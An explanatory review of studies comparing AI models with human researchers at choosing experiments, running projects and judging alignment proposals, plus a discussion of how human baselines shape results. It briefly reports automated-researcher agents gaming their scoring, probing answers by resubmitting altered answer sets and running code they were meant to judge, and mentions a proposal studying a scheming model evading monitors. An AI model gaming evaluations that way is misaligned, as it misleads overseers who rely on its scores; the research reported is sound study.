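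The judge's hindsight makes both figures harder to interpret. Some of the detours may have been sensible choices that happened to fail. The judge knew that the researcher's choice had failed but had to guess where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody had tried it. An optimistic guess can easily make the model's suggestion look better. In the second set, hindsight favoured the researcher instead.

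Anthropic used the second set to check whether the judge was biased towards other Claude models, and the low win rate shows that it didn't automatically prefer them. But the check can't rule out that the judge mostly rewarded the researcher for success and penalised her for failure, which would also have produced a high win rate in the first set and a low one in the second.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because it compares models on the same moments. It suggests that newer models are better at noticing when an investigation is heading the wrong way. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since with 129 moments, chance could move either figure by 8 or 9 points. A second opinion from such a model could be useful to a researcher even if she chooses better than it most of the time. She would still have to decide when to follow its advice, since she doesn't know in advance which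 of her own choices are bad.

### Choosing among their own proposals

Kanke let models decide what to investigate. Six models each read seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026, once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies of the same model. One of the 84 runs failed, and the other 83 produced five proposals each, 415 in total. A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments, so Kanke could compare the proposal a model ranked first in each run with the four it ranked lower.

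The AI judges considered 194 of the proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. Most of the rest were obvious next steps. One paper included an argument that its method gave correct results, and all eight attempts by the four larger models began by proposing the same check of that argument.

The models were worse at ranking the experiments they had proposed. Their first choice matched the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of attempts, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the model had written down first did almost as well. The difference was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. Kanke found no evidence that the rankings were better than the order in which the model wrote the experiments down, although an advantage of 10 points would also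 fit the data.

This order mattered because the models tended to write the obvious experiments first. In 61% of attempts, the first proposal appeared on a list of follow-ups that models had drawn up from the paper alone, compared with 35% for the fifth. The models then picked the first proposal as their favourite 47% of the time. They also tended to prefer experiments that were likely to succeed, although a researcher who always does this will learn less than she could. The predicted result occurred in 47% of first choices and 29% of last choices.

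Designing an experiment didn't seem to help the models predict its result. Kanke measured their forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The models that designed the experiments scored 0.192. Fresh copies of the same models, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, scored about 0.198, and the difference could easily be chance. Both did better than the 0.240 from always predicting the average success rate, so the forecasts contained some information.

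The AI auditors are the study's weak point. They had access to the results and tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher. If they often disagreed, even an excellent ranking would seldom have matched their top choice. No human researchers proposed or ranked experiments, so the study can't show whether people would have done better. Kanke also notes that the models had information that every experiment would run whatever its rank, and they might have reasoned more carefully if their ranking had decided which ones ran.

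An attempt by a single researcher, including running all five experiments, cost about $15 on average, so a laboratory can run them all and look at the results. The ranking only matters when a laboratory can't afford to run every experiment, as with a large training run.

### Running a whole project

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested models on whole projects. They took the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions by human researchers and gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work as if it had been submitted to the conference.

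One question was whether researchers can measure and control a chatbot's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Implementation was a bigger obstacle in an earlier case study, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), where three of four attempts to produce a paper failed during implementation or evaluation.

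The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. The main problem was how the agents decided what to do with those ideas.

Both agents stopped exploring too soon because they overestimated what a small test could settle. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches on data with artificial changes and rejected them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no signal inside the model could do the job, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, having seen some basic positive results.

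The agents also responded badly to criticism. Each could ask AI reviewers for comments, and its own review assistant never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later considered most serious, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

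The agents also misjudged their resources. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another negative review. A person with that much time and money left would probably have tried to fix the paper.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid failures or misrepresented data to make their papers look better. The agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. However, the tests behind these negative results were often too weak to support a conclusion either way.

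GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, had similar problems in a repeat of the alarm project. It found a dataset with real changes instead of artificial ones, a clear improvement. But it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly.

The study covered only two questions, so it is hard to know how far the results generalise. The reviewers knew that the papers were AI-written and had spent months developing their own answers, so they may have judged them more harshly than ordinary reviewers would. The agents also had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had failed to find anything, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon,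 and they published the reviews so that others could check the verdicts.

The study also has no human baseline under the same limits. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more processor time, and a specialist might not be able to write an acceptable paper on either question in six days. The rejections therefore show that the agents fell short of conference standard, but not how much better an expert would have done with the same time and computing. The reviewers' specific objections are better evidence of the agents' judgment, because a researcher doesn't need months to realise that six failed attempts can't prove a method impossible.

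### A fixed problem and an open one

Opus 4.8 came close to the expert baseline in TasteVal but also wrote the two rejected papers, so the difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the model. In TasteVal, someone had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. If the model picked a poor experiment, it lost an hour or two, saw that the score hadn't risen and tried something else. The agents with open questions had no such score, so they had to work out for themselves whether an idea had failed or their test was too small, and nothing corrected them when they got it wrong.

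Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to testing this explanation directly. On four of their problems, they hid the scoring rule and the validation set and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to measure progress. Opus 5 often used public data chosen to resemble what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on its own tests often predicted its real scores poorly.

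Both models lost about half of their efficiency or more, but with only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the version with hidden scoring, so it isn't clear that people would have done better. The models were also still given the problem, so they had to guess how someone would measure success but not whether the problem was worth solving.

Kanke's results fit the same pattern. The models could propose sound experiments but showed little skill at ranking experiments on different questions. Such experiments have no common score, so ranking them requires judging which answer would be more useful. Anthropic's researchers had already chosen what to investigate, and within that investigation the models could often suggest a better step than one that had failed.

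Other differences between the studies might explain part of the pattern. TasteVal scored results by measurement, while the other three studies relied on the opinions of people or models. The open projects also lasted longer, and the agents forgot some of their instructions. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which the agents had known from the start. An agent that forgets instructions after several days might fail at a long project even if it could judge each step well.

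The weakness matters more if research often requires a new problem. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a model that chooses experiments well within a fixed problem could speed up most of the work while people set the direction. Anthropic reports one alignment project in which agents designed every experiment, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be essential to faster AI progress, and say that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on it.

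Forecasts of AI progress are sensitive to the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate for models' skill at choosing experiments into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. The share of simulations in which better research taste alone made progress accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that models are improving just as fast at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure.

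## How do models compare with researchers at judging alignment work?

Models have done little better than chance at predicting which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer, while the researchers agreed with one another on about three quarters of the same pairs. On alignment problems with a clear score, AI agents have found better methods than people did, but largely by making far more attempts.

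Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, including future systems more capable than today's. Reference answers are scarce because many of the field's claims concern systems that don't exist yet. For example, a researcher can measure whether a training method makes a small model lie less often on a benchmark, but not whether it would work on a much more capable model that recognises when it is being tested.

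Bad judgment is therefore harder to notice. If automated researchers fail to find a way to align the next model, people will at least know. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about convincing research with errors that neither people nor agents spot, because people would then wrongly believe that the research had succeeded.

### Ten researchers and 92 pairs of proposals

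Baig and colleagues built TASTE, a test that compares how models and researchers judge proposals for AI safety experiments. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals in answer to those questions. After several rounds of filtering, three proposals remained for each of 45 questions.

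One question was how to anticipate attacks by an AI that secretly works against its developers. A proposed answer was to compare how well a model evades a monitoring system when it knows only the system's design with how well it does when it has also seen records of its own earlier sessions under that system.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (typical model output) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher). Four of them rated each set of three proposals and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Each set took about 18 minutes to rate alone and 12 minutes to discuss. About half of all scores were 1 or 2, and 14% were 4 or 5.

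Baig and colleagues built the test by pairing proposals that the same researcher had rated with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and the reference answer for each pair is that researcher's preference.

The expert baseline comes from the two people who had rated the same proposals but had not discussed them with that researcher. Their scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, excluding ties. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, so the comparison often used one person's score for one proposal and another person's score for the other. This probably lowers the estimate, since some people score more generously than others. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

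The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, with an average of about 52%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%, and the scores would be spread about as widely as these are. So although Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance, the main results don't show that any of the models can do the task.

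The evidence is slightly better for Fable 5. With more reasoning effort, its score rose from 48% to 60% in one format and from 46% to 58% in the other, where it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved in both formats. Both results use the same 92 pairs, though, so the same chance variation could explain both gains.

### Attempts to raise the scores

The standard prompt gave each model the researchers' scoring instructions and asked it to predict which proposal a particular anonymous researcher had scored higher. Baig and colleagues also tried leaving out the instructions, adding examples of the researchers' ratings and comments, and asking the model for its own judgment instead of a prediction.

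| Model | No instructions | Instructions (standard) | Instructions and examples | Instructions, own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 66% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 56% | 64% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 53% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 54% | 47% |

The instructions helped most models, but the examples had mixed effects. Opus 5 scored from 41% to 62% depending on the prompt. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, beat Fable 5 under three of the four prompts, so the ranking of models means little. After seeing examples, models often gave explanations based on crude rules, such as that one researcher tended to mark down projects using artificial data.

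Models also gave too much weight to the question that prompted a proposal. The instructions were to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, since all of them answered it well enough. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% with the question shown and 47% with it hidden. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by 17 points on average, though only to around chance.

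Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs when it could see the questions and 61% when it could not. Baig and colleagues offer the 69% score as a reason to think that future models could close the gap. However, that score is the best result from several ways of dividing a small test, so it probably overstates Fable 5's ability.

Asking models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important gave a more promising result. Five leading models' novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. Their importance ratings correlated strongly with their own preferences and only weakly with the researchers'. The novelty ratings apparently captured a quality that the researchers valued but that had almost no effect on the models' preferences. Telling models to favour novelty might raise their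 scores by bringing them closer to these researchers' taste, but it wouldn't show that more novel projects are better.

### How far to trust the gap

Only the researchers could discuss the proposals with a colleague. Baig and colleagues have defended this difference by arguing that a good reasoning model should get more from its thinking time than from a staged debate. They have also accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

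It isn't clear how much the discussions helped. On pairs answering the same question, researchers who had not talked to each other agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident preferences, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each of these figures rests on fewer than 80 comparisons, so the rise could be chance.

The 77% therefore depends heavily on the filtering, which removed the close comparisons that a laboratory choosing among several good proposals would often face. Pairs that were clear to a researcher may not be clear to a model. Baig and colleagues also used agreement in the same data to justify their filters, which may make the 77% slightly too high.

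Four proposals, which appear in ten pairs each, have a large effect on the result. Without those 40 pairs, the researchers' agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5's score rises to 62%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 8, which could easily be chance with only 52 pairs left. One researcher also supplied the reference answers for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts one person's taste.

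Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the test can't show whether the preferred ones would have produced better research. The Stanford studies give reason to doubt it, because ratings of ideas barely predicted how the finished projects scored. An informal trial by Baig and colleagues also gives reason for doubt. In December 2025, they picked the two proposals they considered best from 40 written by a model and entered them in the real selection for the Fellows Program. The selectors, who didn't know that a model had written them, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

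The newest model in the published results, Opus 5, came out in July 2026. The results leave out Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the three models with the highest compute multipliers in TasteVal.

### Nine agents against two researchers

Work on some alignment problems can be scored, so people and models can be compared without relying on opinion. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the problem of training a capable model using only a weaker model's answers, which is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI smarter than they are. In the main task, the stronger model had to learn which of two chatbot replies people preferred, using the answers of a model about an eighth of its size.

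The score measures how much of the student's potential the training brings out:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points in that gap, a score of 0.75.

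Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Unlike the researchers, the agents could invent their own methods. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of their gain may have come from fitting the test.

Tests on other data suggest that much of the gain was real. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 at judging computer code, where the human baseline was about half that. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

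One method also failed to carry over to Anthropic's own training system. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, performance rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Both Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describe this as a test of the best method, but the full study says the method had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems not to have been tested this way. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured Sonnet 4's preferences too crudely for the method to work, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. Judging which results will hold up elsewhere is an important part of research, and the agents were not scored on it.

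Anthropic suggests that generating many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, though that can only work where ideas take few resources to test and score. It says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

People also supplied some of the judgment behind the agents' success. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these directions, the agents settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 0.7 of the gap. But the agents did worse when the researchers made them follow a fixed workflow. When they planned for themselves, they ran small tests of an idea before committing to a full experiment, which is a sign of good judgment.

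### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

In a second study, outside specialists provided the human baseline. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A behaviour is "well-characterized" if public benchmarks already measure it. The paper's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was a broader claim.

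Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, followed by a score on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark,

share closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product, so a method that closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scores zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

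The 28 researchers averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and could use AI assistants to search the literature and write up the idea. Chen and colleagues then carried out the researchers' 30 ideas, which covered seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

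Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers could not run anything or revise their ideas. The agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150, while the best human idea was one of about four. If the agents worked at a steady pace for the full 48 hours, they would have tested about 20 methods in the first 6.4 hours. So the result doesn't show that a single proposal from an agent is better than a single proposal from a researcher.

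The scoring was also harsh on people who had only one attempt. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A method can score zero because it fails to improve a single benchmark, a problem that a researcher would have found in her first test and might have fixed.

The best ideas for reducing deception show how much the agents' extra attempts may have mattered. The best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, and they differed mainly in their refinements. The human author offered the plan's settings as starting values but never had the chance to adjust them. The agents' version closed 82% of the gap.

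Chen and colleagues also tested whether researchers' ideas make good starting points. Agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both groups of runs reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

The experiment can't show whether this result reflects judgment, because an agent that can test many methods and drop the bad ones may reach similar results whatever its starting point. All these runs also began with a survey of published research, so even the unguided agents had plenty of human guidance. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same published approach. In a single run without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 29.4% when they had the survey.

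The result also seems to conflict with the earlier study, where the researchers' directions helped a lot. Those directions were vague and spread nine agents across different approaches, whereas most of the guided runs here started from one specific idea. But when Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas, the variety didn't help either. The newer model or the shared survey may have made variety less useful.

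The methods from this study still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had used. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The trained model scored 65% on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had used the same test to choose its best attempt, so the 65% may be somewhat too high.

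The two studies are good evidence that agents can improve a measured behaviour quickly and cheaply. Neither study tested whether an agent can tell which problem matters or whether a benchmark measures the right thing, because people had decided both before the agents started. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using such agents to improve how people evaluate alignment work, which might eventually help with the parts of that work that have no score.

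### Arguments that no experiment can settle

Some alignment questions are closer to philosophy, such as what it would mean for an AI to have a goal. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, point out that an argument about such a question is often easier to judge than the answer. Two people who disagree about a moral theory may still agree that a particular objection to it is good. Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of short arguments on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects, then rated the critiques for qualities such as correctness, clarity and strength.

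One argument is meant to reach a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is a mistake because the premise only describes what she believes. Three raters scored this critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Claude Opus 4 scored it at 0.9. A better critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. All three raters scored that critique's strength at 1.

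Cooper and colleagues score a model by checking whether it ranks critiques of the same argument in the same order as a human rater. The penalty for each reversed pair is the difference between the two human ratings, so swapping an excellent critique with a terrible one lowers the score more than swapping two similar ones. Models with greater general ability did better, but turning on their reasoning mode usually didn't help. Opus 4 made a typical mistake when it reached a wrong conclusion without much thought, and examples in the prompt could make models reason more carefully.

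A good score on this test doesn't necessarily show good philosophical judgment. Models wrote about half of the critiques, and these are disproportionately weak, while the researchers' long critiques are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well just by recognising the style. One person rated 946 of the 951 critiques. She checked her largest disagreements with the strongest model raters, which may have brought some of her ratings closer to theirs.

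Only some of the arguments concern AI safety, and the models date from 2025. The results are weak evidence of whether today's models could find the flaw in a new argument that an AI system is safe. Finding such a flaw is harder than rating one someone else has already pointed out.

### Do alignment researchers foresee results?

The automated-researcher studies offer some evidence on how well people in the field predict experiments. Wen and colleagues expected several of the agents' successful directions to fail. They also put a lot of effort into making their tests hard to exploit, but none of them predicted how the agents would cheat. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit the whole set and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Another was to run the code that the student was supposed to judge.

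These are the researchers' own accounts of what surprised them. They show that experienced people missed important results, but not how often their other expectations proved right. The 30 ideas in the study by Chen and colleagues are a little more informative, because each specialist presumably expected her idea to work. Many didn't work by the study's scoring rule, although a first attempt at a training method often needs adjustment.

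Researchers also disagree with one another about what experiments will show. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions about proposals. In 23%, the main cause was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about facts, but not those about how much weight each criterion should get.

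None of these studies asked researchers and models to forecast the same alignment experiment before anyone had run it. For small experiments, it would be practical to describe a planned training run, ask both groups how often the trained model will lie, and then run it. Chen and colleagues suggest building models that forecast such results, so that laboratories can save their longest experiments for the most promising ideas.

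Checking the preferences in TASTE against results would take much more labor and money. A project in the Fellows Program takes two people four months, with a computing budget of $15,000 a month. Carrying out both proposals in each of ten pairs that share no proposals would take 40 people four months, and ten pairs would be too few to distinguish a judge who is right 77% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time.

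## How can the choice of human baseline change the result?

The same model, giving the same answers, can look better or worse than experts depending on what counts as a right answer, whether researchers compare it with one expert or a panel, and whether they use the experts' best attempt or a typical one. In a small test, luck can also create or hide a difference.

### Agreement and accuracy

In TASTE, the test of AI safety proposals, researchers agree with the reference preferences 77% of the time and the best model 60%. To see what these rates might mean for accuracy, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that two judges each pick it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. The judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

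agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.87, this gives 0.757 + 0.017, or about 0.77. Two judges who agree 77% of the time would therefore each be right about 87% of the time. For a model that is right with probability q, the rate of agreement with such a judge is:

agreement = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If the model agrees with the judge 60% of the time, its accuracy, q, is about 0.64. The 17-point gap in agreement becomes a 23-point gap in accuracy, because mistakes in the reference answers pull everyone's agreement score towards 50%.

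TASTE doesn't fit this calculation exactly, because its two judges aren't alike. Baig and colleagues kept only confident, clear-cut preferences as reference answers, but the researchers scored against those answers could have any level of confidence, and the second "judge" is often a mixture of two people. So the reference answers may be more accurate than the judges who score 77% against them. The table shows what the two scores would imply at different levels of accuracy, still assuming that mistakes are independent.

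| Accuracy of the reference answers | Implied accuracy of the other researchers | Implied accuracy of Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 60% |
| 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 87% | 87% | 64% |
| 80% | 95% | 67% |

The researchers score higher in every row, by 17 to 28 points. The 77% figure also excludes seven pairs on which the other researchers' scores tied, but this makes little difference, because Fable 5 scored about 61% on the remaining 85.

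The assumption that mistakes are independent can be roughly checked. If it holds and each researcher is right 87% of the time, the reference answer would be right about 98% of the time when another researcher agrees with it, and half the time when another researcher disagrees. A model with 64% accuracy would then score about 63% on the agreed pairs and 50% on the disputed ones. Fable 5 scored 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons supported the reference answer, and 56% on the 16 where most opposed it. Those scores fit the assumption, but Kimi K3 scored about the same on both groups (57% and 56%), and 16 pairs are too few to confirm or reject it.

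The calculation fails if researchers share a bias. Suppose they all follow the same fashion on 54% of pairs and choose at random on the other 46%. They will agree on 54% + 23% = 77% of pairs, the same rate as researchers who are each right 87% of the time and make independent errors. But if the fashion favours the better proposal only half the time, each researcher is right 50% of the time, and a perfect model would agree with them on only half the pairs. The example is extreme, but the specialists who judged machine-learning ideas for Wen and colleagues came close to it. They usually agreed with their own majority, which was right about half the time.

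The implied accuracy also depends on which pairs stay in the test. Before any discussion or filtering, the TASTE researchers agreed on 53% of the pairs that answered the same question, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 62%. After those steps, the figure for the same researchers is 87%, mainly because the filters removed the close comparisons.

### One expert or a panel

Suppose three experts are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

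0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.94

A paper could accurately report that a model with 90% accuracy beats each of these experts by five percentage points, or that it loses to their majority vote by four.

The panel's advantage depends on the experts making different mistakes. Suppose that every expert gets the same 10% of the questions wrong, and that each is right 94.4% of the time on the rest. Each expert is still right 85% of the time overall. The majority is now right on none of the shared 10% and 99.1% of the rest, or 89% overall, just below the model.

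A panel also gains little when its members do only slightly better than chance. If three independent experts are each right 55% of the time, their majority vote is right only 57% of the time. Many tests of research judgment are this hard, so a panel may not score much higher on them than an individual.

Combining opinions didn't help in TASTE either. Strongly confident researchers agreed with other researchers 59% of the time before discussion. When Baig and colleagues averaged these researchers' scores with their discussion partners' scores, agreement was 57%. Both figures come from fewer than 75 comparisons, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit.

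The right baseline depends on whose work the model would do. If one editor decides alone which papers to reject, the model should be compared with that editor. If a funder relies on a committee, beating the committee's average member isn't enough. A model's answers to the same question can also be combined, but they tend to repeat the same mistakes. In the behavioural study by Lippert and colleagues, averaging helped the researchers more than it helped GPT-4.

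### The best attempt or a typical one

Imagine a problem on which every attempt by a competent researcher scores either 60 or 100, with equal probability. The average is 80. If two experts try it and the baseline is the better attempt, the baseline is 100 unless both score 60, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is therefore:

0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90

A model with the same skill as the experts gets 80 when scored on the average of its runs, so it looks 11% worse than they do. If the researchers instead kept the model's best of six runs, its score would average about 99 and it would look 10% better.

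TasteVal, the test of choosing experiments, compares the best human attempt on each problem with a model's average over six runs, which favors the humans. The 24 human attempts cover eight problems, an average of three each. In the invented example, the best of three attempts would average 95. The real effect depends on how much people differ, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that human performance varied a lot.

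Their measure of hours saved sets an even higher standard. For each score, the baseline is the fewest hours that any expert needed to reach it. Suppose one expert reaches 50 points in 5 hours but finishes at 80, while another reaches 50 in 15 hours but finishes at 90 after 40 hours. The baseline then reaches 50 in 5 hours and 90 in 40, although neither expert did both.

Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30 therefore probably understates its lead over a typical expert in the study. Claude Opus 4.8, at 0.84, may well have done better than a typical expert too. A laboratory with an outstanding researcher would still want to compare the model with her, but the best of two or three attempts partly reflects luck and doesn't necessarily come from the best researcher.

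Other tests can be biased in the opposite direction. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, and illustrates it with invented results. In its examples, human experts average 62%. The model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, but 63.7% with extra supporting software, more computing per question and the best of five answers. A reader who saw only one of the model's scores would think it either was far behind the experts or had caught up.

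### Margins of error

For a score s on n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

The 95% margin of error for a score of 60% on 92 pairs is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/92) = 0.10, or 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The researchers' 77% on 85 pairs has a margin of about 9 points. If the two scores were independent, the margin for the gap between them would be about 13 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points.

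These margins are too narrow because the pairs share proposals, and four proposals appear in ten pairs each. A model that underrates one of these four could lose every pair in which it is the preferred proposal, which could lower the model's score by up to 11 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56% on the whole test but 40% without the pairs that contain these four proposals. As an illustration, if the 92 pairs carried only as much information as 46 independent pairs, the margin for 60% would grow to 14 points and the margin for the gap to about 19, which is more than the gap itself.

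Each proposal could have at most ten pairs, so Baig and colleagues had to choose which pairs to drop. When they instead chose mostly at random, the researchers' agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend calculating the required human sample size in advance. The number of questions can be calculated in a similar way. If the two scores are independent, a study needs about 110 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 77% and 60%. Detecting a gap between 70% and 62% would take about 550 pairs.

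More questions don't make up for having few experts. Two of TASTE's ten researchers supplied 65 of its 92 reference answers, and four supplied none. If experts' true accuracy typically varies by 10 points from person to person, an average over four experts would have a margin of error of about 10 points, even if each answered thousands of questions. A margin calculated only from the number of questions leaves out this variation between experts.

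### Recruiting and testing the experts

Someone called an expert may not be an expert on the question she is asked to judge. McCaslin and colleagues want papers to report participants' exact fields as well as their education or experience, and to disclose anything that could bias the sample, such as recruiting everyone from one research group. The researchers who rated proposals in TASTE sometimes worked outside their own area. Keeping only strongly confident preferences reduces this problem for the reference answers, but not for the researchers compared with them, so their rating outside their area may have lowered the 77%.

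Pay and time affect how hard people try. An expert who gets the same fee for any answer has little reason to spend another hour on a difficult question. The specialists in the study by Wen and colleagues averaged nine minutes per judgment, which may be a fair baseline for a quick opinion but not for a decision that commits a team for months. In TasteVal, the median expert worked for 67 hours, while the median model run lasted 48.

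Researchers also have to decide which tools to allow. TasteVal's baseline represents experts who made their research decisions without AI. Many researchers now work with an AI assistant, and an expert with one might beat both the unaided expert and the model. A tool available to both experts and models can still matter more to one of them. Both could ask an assistant about the progress of their experiments. The experts asked a median of 28 questions per run. The models asked none in about a third of their runs and a median of four in the rest, so removing the assistant would probably have hurt the experts more.

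Giving models and human experts the same information is hard. TASTE instructed judges to mark down proposals that repeated a well-known paper, and to judge as if the date were 1 February 2026. A model that couldn't search and whose training data ended well before then would miss some of the relevant papers. The models also had to predict a particular researcher's preference, while the other researchers gave their own opinions. People who tried to predict a colleague's preference might have scored above 77%.

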